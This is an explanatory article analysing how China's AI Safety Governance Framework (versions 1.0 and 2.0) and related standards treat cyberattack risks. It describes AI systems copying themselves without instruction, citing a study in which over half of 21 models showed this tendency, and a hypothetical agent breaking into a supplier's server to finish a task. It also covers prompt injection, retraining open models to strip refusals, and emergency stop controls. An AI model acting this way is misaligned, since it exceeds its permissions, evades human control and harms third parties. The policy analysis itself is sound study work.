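# Cyberattack Risks in China's AI Safety Governance Framework: Versions 1.0 and 2.0 and What Followed

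## How China writes AI safety rules, and where a framework stands among them

The AI Safety Governance Framework is a Chinese document that lists the risks of artificial intelligence and pairs them with countermeasures. National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260), a standards committee, released the first version on 9 September 2024, the second on 15 September 2025 and the third on 14 September 2026, each during the country's annual cybersecurity week. All three versions list cyberattacks among the risks, and none is binding. How much such a document matters depends on the bodies behind it and on whether its contents are later written into binding rules.

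### The regulator, the committee and the emergency centre

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates the internet, data and AI. It grew out of an office that the government set up within the propaganda system in 2011 to clean up online content. The Cybersecurity Law of 2016 and two data laws of 2021 then gave it powers over network security, data exports and privacy. DigiChina's *Behind the Facade of China's Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022), an analysis from a Stanford University project, explains that the CAC is officially "a single institution with two nameplates", one for the state and one for the Communist Party. In 2022 the CAC fined the ride-hailing firm DiDi US$1.2 billion and withheld the full decision on national-security grounds. Because it can impose such large penalties, companies have good reason to read even the advice issued under its guidance.

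TC260, which writes standards, formally belongs to the standards bureaucracy. An entry in the database of UNIDIR, a United Nations research institute, titled *全国信息安全标准化技术委员会 (National Information Security Standardization Technical Committee) (TC260)*, dates it to April 2002 and lists the Standardization Administration of China as the related body. However, Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, count TC260 among the organisations under the CAC. Personnel links support their view. A chief engineer of the CAC has served as the committee's vice chairman, according to USITO's *TC260 Internal Working Group Conference Held in Qingdao*. SESEC, a project that posts a European standards expert to China, reported that a later CAC chief engineer and an official of the market regulator laid out the priorities at the committee's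 standards week in September 2025, which more than 900 Chinese participants attended.

CNCERT, the national computer emergency response centre, handles cyber incidents and runs a national database of software vulnerabilities. UNIDIR's *National Computer Network Emergency Response Technical Team/Coordination Center of China (CNCERT/CC)* describes it as a non-governmental, non-profit technical centre founded in 2001, but there is reason to doubt the "non-governmental" label. In 2018 China's leaders moved the National Computer Network and Information Security Management Center from the industry ministry to the CAC, and DigiChina's *China's Cyberspace Authorities Set to Gain Clout in Reorganization* calls that centre "essentially coterminous" with CNCERT. The centre also develops tools for the Great Firewall, China's internet censorship system, so more or less one organisation handles both incident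 response and censorship technology, under one regulator.

The job of organising the framework's drafting has moved among these bodies. CNCERT organised the work on version 2.0, according to a CAC statement translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. TC260 organised the work on version 3.0, and Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) names two participants, the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and a data and technology support centre of the CAC. That notice doesn't mention CNCERT, but its list of participants is open-ended, so the omission may mean little. According to both announcements, the CAC guided the work.

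### From statute to technical document

The National People's Congress's *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) governs how Chinese authorities make binding rules. China Justice Observer's *How Many Laws Are There in China?* ranks the constitution highest, followed by laws, administrative regulations and departmental rules. Standards are a separate system with their own statute, the *Standardization Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017), as published by LexisNexis China. Article 2 divides national standards into mandatory ones, which companies must follow, and recommended ones, which the state encourages them to follow.

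| Instrument | Who issues it | Must a company follow it? |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Yes |
| Administrative regulation | State Council, the central government | Yes |
| Departmental rule, often titled "measures" | A ministry or a regulator such as the CAC | Yes |
| Mandatory national standard (GB) | National standards authorities | Yes |
| Recommended national standard (GB/T) | National standards authorities | Only if a law, a regulator or a contract requires it |
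| TC260 technical document | TC260 | Only if a law, a regulator or a contract requires it |

Nobody may make, sell, import or provide a product or service that fails a mandatory standard, according to China Justice Observer's summary of the law. The legal status of the CAC's own measures is less clear. The CAC issues them as departmental rules, which are supposed to come from agencies of the State Council, but it formally sits under the party's Central Committee. DigiChina therefore leaves open what the measures are in strict law.

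The framework belongs in the bottom row. In the statement that Geopolitechs translated, the CAC calls version 2.0 a "technical document" of the committee. But a regulator can require companies to comply with a document in the bottom row before they get something they need. SESEC's *Overview of Standards for Cross-border Data Transfer* (2024) contains a clear case. TC260 had published a practice guide on sending personal information abroad. An official announcement on certification then required compliance with the guide from any company that sends such data abroad and wants its handling of personal information certified, although the guide's own rank stayed the same.

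A technical document on AI followed a similar path. In February 2024 TC260 released its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), known by its number, TC260-003. The document supports the CAC's 2023 Interim Measures on generative AI, which are binding and require providers of certain public AI services to file with the authorities. TC260-003 says that a provider that files should assess its service by the document's methods and submit the report. In practice, providers had to pass this assessment to enter the market. In 2025 the document's contents moved into a higher category, the recommended standard, with SAMR and SAC's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025).

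No filing procedure backed the framework at first. The introduction to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) gives its purpose as implementing a diplomatic initiative and promoting consensus. The framework can guide standards writers and ministries on what to work on next. Sheehan and Singer compare version 2.0 to the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards institute, which is also voluntary, but they expect China to turn such guidance into binding standards and rules much faster than the United States would. Their best evidence is that TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to carry out version 1.0 only four months after the framework. They also read the framework as addressed mainly to Chinese ministries, standards bodies and developers. The official English translation suggests a foreign audience as well, but the CAC chose to launch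 version 2.0 at a domestic cybersecurity week rather than at the UN General Assembly a week later.

This is a reasonable case for taking the framework seriously as a preview of future rules, but a much weaker one for expecting a rule on any particular risk it lists. Version 2.0 covers nearly thirty risks, and Sheehan and Singer acknowledge that control of politically sensitive content has been the main driver of China's binding AI rules so far. A risk can therefore stay on the list for years without becoming the subject of a rule.

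### Anquan: one word for safety and security

The framework's Chinese title contains the word *anquan* (安全), which can mean "safety", "security" or both. English-speaking AI researchers tend to use "safety" for accidents and misbehaving systems and "security" for defence against deliberate attack. *Anquan* is also part of the Chinese term for cybersecurity, *wangluo anquan* (literally "network security"), which appears in TC260's name.

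Translators render the same Chinese word as "safety" in some titles and "security" in others. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University used "safety" in its translated title of TC260-003, reasoning that the text deals mainly with accidents and unforeseen problems. The committee's own English title uses "security". The framework's official English title uses "safety", while Xinhua's *China releases security governance framework concerning AI* (2024) uses "security". The bilingual title of a set of Chinese industry commitments from 2025, reproduced in IT之家's *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布* (2025), translates the word as "security and safety".

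The word *anquan* also covers political content. An appendix to TC260-003 lists 31 *anquan* risks in training data and model output. The list starts with violations of "socialist core values", the first of which is incitement to subvert state power. It then covers discrimination, commercial wrongs such as copyright infringement, harms to individuals such as defamation, and wrong or useless answers in sensitive fields like medicine. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) similarly groups invented answers, poisoned training data and foreign governments cutting off the supply of chips as "inherent" *anquan* risks of AI.

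Such a list is easy to misread in translation. An entry called an "AI safety risk" may concern forbidden speech rather than dangerous capabilities, and one filed under "security" may concern a model that makes things up rather than hackers. The total number of "safety risks" in a Chinese document is almost no help in comparing it with a Western one. The only way to avoid these mistakes is to ignore the heading and look at what each entry describes.

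### What existed before September 2024

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023 in a speech at the Belt and Road Forum, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). It is a statement of principles for other governments to endorse. The text, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), includes calls to keep AI under human control, test systems according to their level of risk, and fight misuse by terrorists and transnational criminal groups, but does not mention cyberattacks. It also opposes "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the AI supply chain, a complaint that version 3.0 of the framework repeats almost word for word.

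TC260-003 briefly addresses the misuse and long-term risks of generative AI. Its drafters included CNCERT and companies such as Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and Huawei Cloud. Under Chapter 4, on general provisions, providers should watch the technology's long-term risks and be cautious about AI that may be able to "deceive humans, self-replicate, and self-modify". They should also focus on the risk that someone uses generative AI "to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons". These concerns therefore appeared in a Chinese technical document more than six months before version 1.0 of the framework.

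That sentence is in chapter 4, outside the assessment that a provider carries out, which covers chapters 5 to 8. The provider builds a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering the 31 listed risks, with at least 50 questions for each political or discriminatory risk and 20 for each of the others. It draws samples of at least 1,000 questions, and 90 per cent of the model's answers must be free of the listed risks. In a separate test, the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it ought to refuse and no more than 5 per cent of those it ought to answer. Malware is not one of the 31 risks. A request for malicious code might count as "other content prohibited by laws and administrative regulations", but no provision requires a provider to include one in the question bank, so a company could pass every numerical test without finding out whether its model writes working malware.

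### Attacks on AI, with AI and by AI

"Cyberattack" can mean three different things in a list of AI risks.

Attackers can target an AI system by hiding instructions in text it will process (prompt injection), corrupting its training data, or tampering with its trained parameters. Most of the defenses are ordinary cybersecurity measures, such as monitoring inputs and auditing code.

In human misuse, a person uses an AI system to attack someone else, for instance by having it write malware or break into a hospital's network. The model may be working exactly as its developer built it, so securing the developer's servers does not protect the hospital. Developers can reduce the risk by training the model to refuse, watching for suspicious accounts, and testing before release how much the model would add to an attacker's abilities.

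In an autonomous cyberattack, an AI agent (a system that plans and acts through software tools) breaks into a computer without being asked to, because doing so helps it finish a legitimate task. Training a model to refuse malicious requests doesn't prevent this, since the request was innocent. Protection has to come from limits on what the agent can access and from people who are able to stop it.

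In version 3.0, TC260 has separate entries for the spread of attack capability to human attackers and for attacks that agents start by themselves. The entry on human attackers also uses the word "autonomous", which can mislead, for cyber weapons that such people might build and release. Attacks with these weapons are still misuse, because a person intended the attack, however many steps the machine then took alone. Some cases are harder to classify. If an outsider plants instructions on a web page to hijack a company's agent and attack a third party, that is both an attack on an AI system and misuse of it, but it is not autonomous in this sense because the outsider intended the attack.

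Before the framework, Chinese drafters had paid these dangers very unequal attention. Chapter 7 of TC260-003, which is in the part that providers must assess, requires a provider to monitor inputs continuously for malicious attacks on its service, including injection attacks and floods of traffic meant to knock it offline. The only coverage of misuse for hacking was a single mention of malware in chapter 4. No provision covered an agent that starts an attack on its own, and the closest was the caution about self-replicating AI.

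## Version 1.0 (September 2024): two entries on cyberattacks

TC260-003 mentioned malware once. Version 1.0 of the framework, published a little over six months later, has two entries on attacks that use AI. One covers everyday hacking, and the other lists "cyber weapons" alongside nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The countermeasures are much less detailed than the descriptions of the risks, though how much less depends on how much weight one gives to a table at the back of the document.

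### Twenty-six risks

The official English text of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024) is 27 pages long. It starts with principles and a list of 26 risks, then covers technical measures, broader governance measures, and advice for developers, service providers and users. A table at the end matches every risk to measures from the earlier chapters.

Thirteen of the risks are "inherent", meaning they come from the technology's own models and algorithms, its data, or the systems it runs on. Seven of these entries mention attackers or malicious interference, so the framework gives far more space to attacks on AI than to attacks that use AI.

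The other thirteen risks come from the way people use AI, and TC260 sorts them under four headings.

| Heading | Risks |
|---|---|
| Cyberspace | Harmful content; deepfakes and unlabelled output; leaks by careless staff; **cyberattacks**; security flaws that spread when developers reuse a model |
| Real-world | AI failures in sectors such as energy and transport; ordinary crime; **misuse of dual-use items, including cyber weapons** |
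| Cognitive | "Information cocoons" (filter bubbles); propaganda and "cognitive warfare" |
| Ethical | Discrimination and a widening "intelligence divide"; disruption of the social order; AI that escapes human control |

The "cyberspace" heading covers more than the English word suggests. Its first entry is about content that threatens "ideological security", among other things, and its fourth is about hacking. A year later, Geopolitechs mistakenly described version 1.0 as having a further class of "derivative" risks, such as the electricity use of data centres. The 2024 text has only the inherent and application classes and doesn't mention electricity use.

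### Everyday hacking and cyber weapons

Entry 3.2.1(d), "Risks of abuse for cyberattacks", covers people who use AI to attack faster or with less effort. It lists finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, cracking passwords, writing malicious code, sending phishing emails, scanning networks, and social engineering (tricking people into giving up access). Criminals did all of this before AI, but TC260 says AI lowers the threshold for attacking and makes defence harder. The "automatic cyberattacks" the entry mentions are still misuse, since a person launches them. The entry doesn't mention who the victims might be or how much damage they might suffer.

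Entry 3.2.2(c) concerns dual-use items, a term from export control for goods and technologies with both civilian and military uses. It warns that AI could greatly reduce the skill that non-experts need to make or use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. It also warns that AI could be used to design "cyber weapons that launch network attacks on a wide range of potential targets" by automatically finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The wording of this second warning is close to that of the 2023 US executive order on AI.

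Both entries include exploiting vulnerabilities, but they differ, at least roughly, in scale. The cyberattack entry would cover a thief who has a chatbot write phishing emails to the staff of one company. A program that searches a whole country for unpatched hospital and bank servers, and breaks into each one it finds, looks much more like the cyber weapon of the dual-use entry. Only the dual-use entry names serious risks to national security, economic security and public health security.

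The entries also differ in what the AI contributes. In the cyberattack entry it helps with the steps of an attack, and in the dual-use entry it helps design a weapon, which its owner could then use repeatedly or pass on. The dual-use entry mentions non-experts only in the half of the sentence about physical weapons. Read strictly, the concern about cyber weapons therefore extends to skilled attackers, including those who work for governments, but this reading is tentative because it relies on the punctuation of a translation.

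TC260 defines neither "cyber weapon" nor "wide range", and sets no minimum number of victims or amount of damage. A ransomware gang that uses AI to scan thousands of small firms could fall under either entry, because it has many targets but an ordinary criminal motive. The classification matters because the two entries have different countermeasures.

### What the closing table prescribes

The closing table gives paragraph numbers for its technical countermeasures, so a reader can look up what TC260 proposes for each risk.

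The only numbered measure that Version 1.0 lists for cyberattacks is 4.2.1(a), which calls for a security mechanism to keep a model from "being interfered and tampered during operation", so that its outputs stay reliable. This would help a company whose own model is under attack. It does nothing against misuse, because a model can work reliably while writing phishing emails for an attacker.

On a more charitable reading, "interfered" might include jailbreaking, where a user words a request to get around a model's refusals. Elsewhere TC260 warns of "malicious interference and inductions", and "inductions" could well mean such prompts. Paragraph 4.2.1(a) would then protect a model's refusals, but this only helps if the model already refuses requests for help with hacking, and no measure in version 1.0 specifically calls for training it to do so.

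The framework addresses the dual-use entry better, with two measures. Under 4.2.2(a), AI systems should offer only what fits the user's actual situation, without features that people might abuse. This is workable for a narrow product such as a bank's customer-service bot, which doesn't need to scan networks or run code. It is much harder to apply to a general coding assistant, because defenders want it to be able to find vulnerabilities, which is also an ability that people might abuse.

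Paragraph 4.2.2(b) calls for better tracing of how customers use an AI system, to prevent "high-risk application scenarios". Its examples are nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles, but not cyber weapons, which TC260 had listed in the same sentence as those weapons five pages earlier. The words "such as" leave the list open, so a provider could also trace hacking under this paragraph, though nothing prompts it to do so.

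The training data guidance also omits cyberattacks. Under 4.1.2(c), developers should select their data strictly to exclude sensitive material on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. The omission is easier to defend here. Most users would never miss a paper on nerve agents, but a model that has learned to write and repair code has already learned much of what an attacker needs, and a developer probably couldn't remove that knowledge without making the model a worse programmer.

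### A gap or a careless table

The table is a poor basis for concluding that TC260 overlooked misuse for hacking, because other rows match just as badly.

| Risk | Technical measure in the table | Problem with the match |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal or false content, 3.2.1(a) | 4.2.1(a), protection from tampering | A model can produce such content without any tampering |
| Deepfakes and unlabelled output, 3.2.1(b) | 4.2.1(a), protection from tampering | Labelling is the obvious remedy, and 4.1.3(a) proposes it |
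| Cyberattacks, 3.2.1(d) | 4.2.1(a), protection from tampering | The attacker can use the model as it is |
| AI failures in transport, medicine and other sectors, 3.2.2(a) | 4.2.2(b), tracing end use to prevent weapons-making | Tracing weapons-makers won't stop a self-driving car from making errors |
| Dual-use items, 3.2.2(c) | 4.2.2(a) and (b), limits on features and tracing of end use | The row omits 4.1.2(c), the exclusion of weapons data from training |

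The table's dual-use row omits one of the document's most concrete measures against dual-use risk, the exclusion of weapons data. The table lists that measure only beside bad training data and data leakage.

Hacking seems to be paired with the measure on tampering because of how the table is built. In every row, the technical measures come from the heading that matches the risk's own, so cyberspace risks get only cyberspace measures and data risks get only data measures. The cyberspace heading has five risks but only two measures, one on tampering and the other on sensitive data in outputs. Hacking had to be paired with one of these, and although neither fits well, the one on tampering is closer.

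Version 1.0 also contains broader measures that could apply to cyberattacks. Its table assigns a single set of governance measures to all thirteen application risks. One of these, paragraph 5.1, would strengthen the management of end use and set requirements for "specific users" and "specific scenarios" to prevent abuse, which could include hacking. Paragraph 5.7 proposes a system for sharing information about threats, along with emergency plans and drills. The table lists it only beside the inherent risks of AI systems, but its wording covers safety incidents "related to AI technologies" in general, which could include an attack carried out with a chatbot.

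Chapter 6, which gives advice for particular groups, isn't in the table, but it probably contains the most useful provision against a hacker with a commercial account. Under 6.2(i), service providers should reserve the right in their contracts to take corrective measures or end the service early when they detect misuse. Two neighbouring paragraphs recommend monitoring risks in real time and promptly reporting security incidents to the authorities.

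Ending a service does not stop someone who has downloaded an open-weight model from using it, whatever the developer's contract says. TC260 took up this problem in 2025. Version 1.0 treats the reuse of models mainly as a way for security flaws to spread, and paragraph 5.5 encourages open-source release. Even for hosted models, TC260 does not explain what misuse for hacking looks like or how a provider might detect it.

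The gap is real but narrower than the table suggests. Version 1.0 has general tools against misuse of any kind, but it lacks a measure specific to hacking and, above all, a test. Under paragraphs 6.1(g) and (h), developers should run regular safety and security evaluations with diverse test data, using methods such as sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments). Neither paragraph mentions measuring how much a model could help an attacker. A developer could follow this advice fully, and keep chemical-weapons papers out of its training data, without ever testing whether its model can write an exploit.

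### A registration threshold without a number

Paragraph 5.1 also proposes registering AI systems "whose computing and reasoning capacities have reached a certain threshold", as well as those that serve specific industries. This is the closest version 1.0 comes to special treatment for powerful models. Registered systems would have to be capable of "safety protection" throughout their life cycle, from design to maintenance.

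TC260 gives neither a number nor a unit for the threshold. "Computing capacity" might mean the number of operations used to train a model, or the power of the hardware that runs it. A threshold for "reasoning capacity" would presumably be a score on some test, but the document doesn't specify one. TC260 also doesn't say which authority would keep the register or which industries are concerned.

Two early accounts differ on what registration would involve. MLex's *Update to China's AI framework* (2024), a regulatory news service's report from the day of release, calls it a "record-filing requirement" and mentions it alongside the filing system that China already applied to developers of large models. DLA Piper's *China releases AI safety governance framework* (2024), a law firm's client alert, goes further and interprets the paragraph as proposing assessment and approval before a system reaches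 the market.

The English verb "register" fits the milder reading better. The two readings may differ little in practice, since a provider that filed under the existing rules already had to pass a safety assessment.

DLA Piper also expected the threshold to narrow the state's control. It said that the existing approach required approval for all AI systems, and that paragraph 5.1 would require it only for those above the threshold or in the chosen industries. This overstates the existing duty, which applied to providers of certain services to the public, but the expected narrowing is plausible. A threshold could exempt small systems or add burdens for large ones, and without a number nobody could tell which TC260 intended.

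A threshold on computing and reasoning would at least pick out the strongest general models, which are likely to include those most useful to a hacker, but the document doesn't make that connection. Registration comes with no test for dangerous capabilities, and the proposed "testing and assessment system based on AI risk levels" has no levels yet. DLA Piper contrasts version 1.0, which only identifies areas where harm might occur, with the EU's AI Act, which divides AI systems into four risk levels and attaches rules to each. Version 1.0 therefore lists phishing emails and cyber weapons together without formally ranking them, and TC260 didn't add a scheme for grading risks until 2025.

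### One sentence on loss of control

The last of the 26 risks, 3.2.4(c), is that AI may become "uncontrollable in the future". TC260 says in a single sentence that AI might acquire outside resources on its own, replicate itself, become self-aware, seek power and try to seize control from humans. This goes well beyond the caution in TC260-003. Oddly, the framework groups this risk under ethical risks with the entry before it, which is about changing attitudes to employment, fertility and education.

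The table's countermeasure for loss of control is 4.2.4(b), which recommends efficient emergency controls for AI in government departments, critical information infrastructure and other areas that affect public safety and health. Chapter 6 adds that users in these sectors should keep AI under human authorisation and be able to switch quickly to manual methods after an accident. This advice is sensible for users such as power companies, but it helps less if loss of control begins at the developer, where a new model runs before customers use it. For developers, the closest provisions are a general call for reliable "alignment algorithms", meaning methods of making a model act as people intend, and the advice that commercial versions should be able to revert to earlier ones.

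An AI that acquired resources or copied itself without permission might well have to break into other people's computers. The entry doesn't make that connection, and an AI could also acquire resources without hacking, such as by renting servers. Version 1.0 therefore has no entry on autonomous cyberattacks, and this sentence is the closest it comes to one. The English text uses the phrase "loss of control" in a different entry, 3.2.2(a), which covers systems such as self-driving cars that fail because of improper use or an outside attack.

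### How readers took it in 2024

Officials presented the document as a broad achievement and said little about hacking. According to China Daily (2024), TC260 described it as "essential technical guidance" for a secure, reliable, fair and transparent environment for AI research and use. MLex reported that Gao Lin, who headed the CAC's cybersecurity coordination bureau, called it one of the year's "landmark achievements" in AI governance and stressed its ideas about tiered classification and shared governance.

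The commentary most focused on extreme risks came from AI Safety in China, a newsletter from Concordia AI. It credited the framework with "substantial treatment of frontier AI risks", naming biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but said the technical measures "largely lack provisions targeted at these frontier risks". This is right about cyberattacks and loss of control but a little harsh on biological weapons, for which version 1.0 has an exclusion of training data and a provision on tracing end use.

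DLA Piper was more generous and found that the technical measures "generally track to the identified risks". That is true of the headings but not of the individual rows. The firm also wrote that sensitive weapons data "must not" go into training, but the official English version uses "should". The difference matters because the document is not binding.

SESEC's *China Releases AI Safety Governance Framework* treated the framework as a neutral "toolbox" that other countries could adapt. SESEC expected new Chinese standards to follow the framework's basic elements within months, and lawmakers to draw on it if China wrote AI-specific legislation. Four standards were then open for public comment, covering the basic security of generative AI services, data annotation, training data, and the labelling of AI-generated content. None appeared from its title to address misuse for hacking, so companies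 had no reason to expect the cyberattack entries to become standards first.

Haynes Boone's *China Publishes the AI Security Governance Framework* (2024), another law firm's alert, called the text "non-binding yet helpful guidance" and compared it with the AI Risk Management Framework that NIST had published in January 2023. The American framework sets out what an organisation should do under four functions, "govern", "map", "measure" and "manage", and leaves each organisation to work out which risks it faces, whereas TC260 starts from a fixed list of risks. The NIST framework therefore has no numbered entries to compare with 3.2.1(d) or 3.2.2(c). NIST was covering misuse separately, so a comparison of only these two documents could understate American guidance on the subject. Four months after version 1.0 came out, NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute issued a second public draft of its misuse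 guidelines, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025).

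## Version 2.0 (September 2025): open models, loss of control and risk grades

TC260 released the second version of the framework on 15 September 2025, a year and six days after the first. In the preface, the drafters attribute the quick revision to AI having advanced "beyond expectation". *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) reports that they meant two advances. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, had made AI much more capable, and developers had released small but strong open-weight models that far more people could run. Both changes matter for hacking, because an intrusion is a long chain of steps, the kind of task reasoning models are good at, and because no provider can cut off an intruder who runs a model on their own computer.

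TC260 responded with new warnings about open models, a new principle on loss of control and a scheme for grading risks. It seems to have changed little in its treatment of cyberattacks, and it may have dropped the phrase "cyber weapons".

### Who drafted it

CNCERT organised the drafting, but many others took part. In the acknowledgements, Sheehan and Singer found the country's most influential government-adjacent technical organisations, along with leading laboratories, universities and companies, including Alibaba and Huawei. *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (Lin, 2025) credits "the Chinese government" with drafting the text together with such institutions. This overstates the framework's official status, since the CAC presented it as a technical document of a standards committee.

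Alibaba publishes some of the most widely used open-weight models, so at least one company involved had a lot to lose from strict rules on such models. The list of acknowledgements doesn't show who argued for what, so we can't tell from it whether Alibaba's involvement is why the measures on open models are weak.

### Hacking stays and cyber weapons apparently go

The exact wording is in the bilingual text that the CAC attached to its announcement. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* offers the same text for download. Sheehan and Singer, Jiang, SESEC and Geopolitechs all describe what changed between the versions, and none of them mentions a change to the entry on cyberattacks. This is weak evidence that the entry stayed much the same, because a few added or deleted techniques would probably have seemed too minor to mention.

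In version 1.0, the entry on "dual-use items and technologies" covered both physical weapons and cyber weapons in a single sentence. In version 2.0, according to Sheehan and Singer, the entry concerns "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. In the passage Jiang quotes, TC260 explains that developers train models on broad data that may include the basics of such weapons, and that some systems can also look up information. It warns that extremists or terrorists could use these abilities to learn how to make and use the weapons, which would undermine existing arms controls. Neither the entry's title nor the passage Jiang quotes mentions cyber weapons, and Geopolitechs' summary mentions only nuclear and biochemical knowledge. TC260 probably cut cyber weapons from the entry or moved them elsewhere, but Jiang doesn't reproduce the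 whole entry, so the rest could still mention them.

A sensible reason for such a cut is that the new entry is about knowledge that terrorists lack and a model might supply, which fits a nerve agent better than a cyber weapon. An attacker can't look up a flaw that nobody has found yet, and needs skill at reading code to find it. The cut would also remove the overlap between the two entries of version 1.0.

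However, only the dual-use entry had tied attacks using AI to national and economic security. Without that entry, a program that shuts down hospitals across a province would come under the same heading as a phishing email, unless TC260 also rewrote the cyberattack entry to cover attacks on that scale.

In the new title, "loss of control" means that governments lose control over who has dangerous knowledge, but elsewhere in version 2.0 it means that people lose control over an AI. Counting how often the phrase appears would therefore be a poor measure of Chinese concern about AI escaping human control.

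TC260 still advises developers to exclude sensitive weapons data from training, in nearly the same words as in 2024. But it now also warns about retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system searches outside documents and gives the model passages relevant to the user's question. Filtering the training data doesn't address this risk, because the model can read a retrieved paper that it wasn't trained on. Retrieval helps hackers at least as much as weapons-makers. A newly announced software flaw is too recent to be in any model's training data, but a model that can search the web can read the announcement the same day and start writing code to exploit the flaw. In the passages that Sheehan and Singer and Jiang quote, TC260 describes the retrieval risk only for physical weapons.

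### Open models and "malicious models"

Sheehan and Singer call version 2.0 the first authoritative Chinese discussion of risks from models with open weights. It covers two quite different dangers.

The first is that a defect in a base model spreads to the models that other developers build from it. Suppose a hidden instruction tricks a popular open model into revealing its user's passwords. If a thousand companies adapt the model for their own products, most of those products will inherit the weakness, and an attacker who knows the trick can use it against all the products that did. This is an attack on AI systems, and TC260 had already listed the danger in 2024. Version 2.0 applies the point to open models and adds that defects may worsen as they spread.

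The second danger is new. TC260 warns that open foundation models make it "easier for criminals to train 'malicious models'". Even if the original model has no defects, a criminal can download its weights and train it a little further on phishing emails and attack code until it stops refusing. The criminal can then run the result on private hardware, where there is no service provider to notice the misuse or end a contract.

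TC260 proposes to address both dangers by strengthening the "assessment of security flaws propagation from foundation models and open-source models". Sheehan and Singer understandably find this unsatisfying. Such an assessment could catch the password trick before other companies inherit it, but it would not stop the criminal from misusing a model that works as intended.

A natural way for a standards writer to turn this vague recommendation into a test would be to count it as a "security flaw" if a model's refusals disappear after an hour of extra training. Before publishing a model, developers would then have to test how easily extra training removes its refusals. Nothing Sheehan and Singer report suggests that TC260 meant this.

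More direct remedies were already under study in China. AI Safety in China describes two papers from the summer of 2025:

- Researchers at South China University of Technology trained models to answer harmful questions with irrelevant but harmless text, such as instructions for making coffee in place of instructions for a bomb. If an attacker then retrains the model to be harmful, it loses its general ability to follow instructions and becomes useless.
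- A team from Peking University and Tsinghua University tried to erase hazardous knowledge from a model's internal representations, using a mathematical operation that later training is not supposed to be able to reverse.

Developers would have to apply both methods before release, because they lose control of an open-weight model afterward. The first looks more promising against hacking, because a model that breaks under malicious retraining could keep its programming skills for everyone else. Version 2.0 could have recommended that developers try such methods, or at least report whether they had, but none of the accounts mentions such a recommendation.

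The warning also concerns an activity that China's binding rules mostly did not regulate. A group of legal scholars and co-authors from Alibaba and DeepSeek explained in *Science* that Chinese regulation focuses on companies that provide AI services and exempts research and the open release of models. According to AI Safety in China, they considered this good for innovation but saw possible "extreme risks" from misuse of open models and suggested "a more cautious approach" to the most advanced ones. The group included the lead drafters of two proposed AI laws, so concern about open models extended beyond the committee that wrote the framework.

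### Loss of control was already in version 1.0

Version 1.0 already had entries on weapons of mass destruction and on AI that develops uncontrollable behaviour, though some commentary gives the impression that Chinese policy first took up loss of control in version 2.0. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology who specialises in cybersecurity, wrote that version 2.0 "brought the existential risks that AI might bring" into policy considerations (Sheehan and Singer's translation), and gave those two risks as examples. Taken literally, this claim is wrong about both.

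The passage that Jiang quotes from version 2.0 describes the danger in the same five steps as the 2024 entry, in the same order, from acquiring outside resources to competing with humans for control. The main addition is that these steps might follow a sudden and unexpected "leap" in intelligence. This matters because a leap, unlike a gradual rise, would not give regulators time to add to the controls they already had.

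The biggest change in the framework's treatment of loss of control is its prominence, as version 1.0 put it at the very end of the list. In version 2.0, TC260 added a governance principle on trustworthy applications and preventing loss of control, which Hong said should guard against runaway risks to human survival. A new appendix of principles for trustworthy AI puts human control first and calls for controls at critical stages so that people keep "the final decision-making authority".

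The proposed tools are "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. In ordinary usage, a circuit breaker trips automatically when something crosses a limit, and a one-click control is a stop button for a human operator. In an autonomous cyberattack, an agent asked to repair a company's failing program might break into a supplier's server to get a file it needs. A circuit breaker would stop the agent if someone had set it to trip whenever the agent contacts an unapproved computer. The stop button would work only if someone were watching and understood what they saw, and the operator might think the agent was simply repairing the program until the supplier reported the break-in.

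Stopping the agent doesn't undo the break-in or recover any stolen passwords. With an open-weight model, whoever runs the copy controls the stop button. These tools are reasonable for a company that runs its own agents and monitors them closely, but they depend on limits and monitoring that somebody still has to specify.

By this time, the worry about self-copying AI had some experimental support. AI Safety in China reports that Shanghai AI Lab tested 21 language models in two realistic situations where a model had a reason to copy itself but no instruction to do so. In one, a service came under heavy load, and in the other, the model's own computing resources were shrinking. The researchers looked for whether the model noticed that something had to be done, formed the intention to replicate, made the copy, and checked that it had worked. More than half of the models showed a tendency towards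 "uncontrolled self-replication". An autonomous cyberattack would also begin with an AI taking a drastic step that nobody requested because the step serves its task, although the behaviour in these tests falls well short of breaking into a stranger's computer to survive.

Not all Chinese institutions considered loss of control urgent. In a report covered by a later issue of AI Safety in China, a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk from very advanced AI but ranked it as a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term. The same think tank found that most of the coding models it evaluated lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for hacking, a risk that doesn't depend on AI becoming more advanced.

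### The third class of risks

Version 2.0 adds a class of "derivative" risks to the inherent and application risks of version 1.0. These are the wider effects of AI on society and the environment. SESEC lists job replacement, pressure on energy and other resources, bias, and threats to education and innovation. Jiang also lists emotional dependence on human-like AI products.

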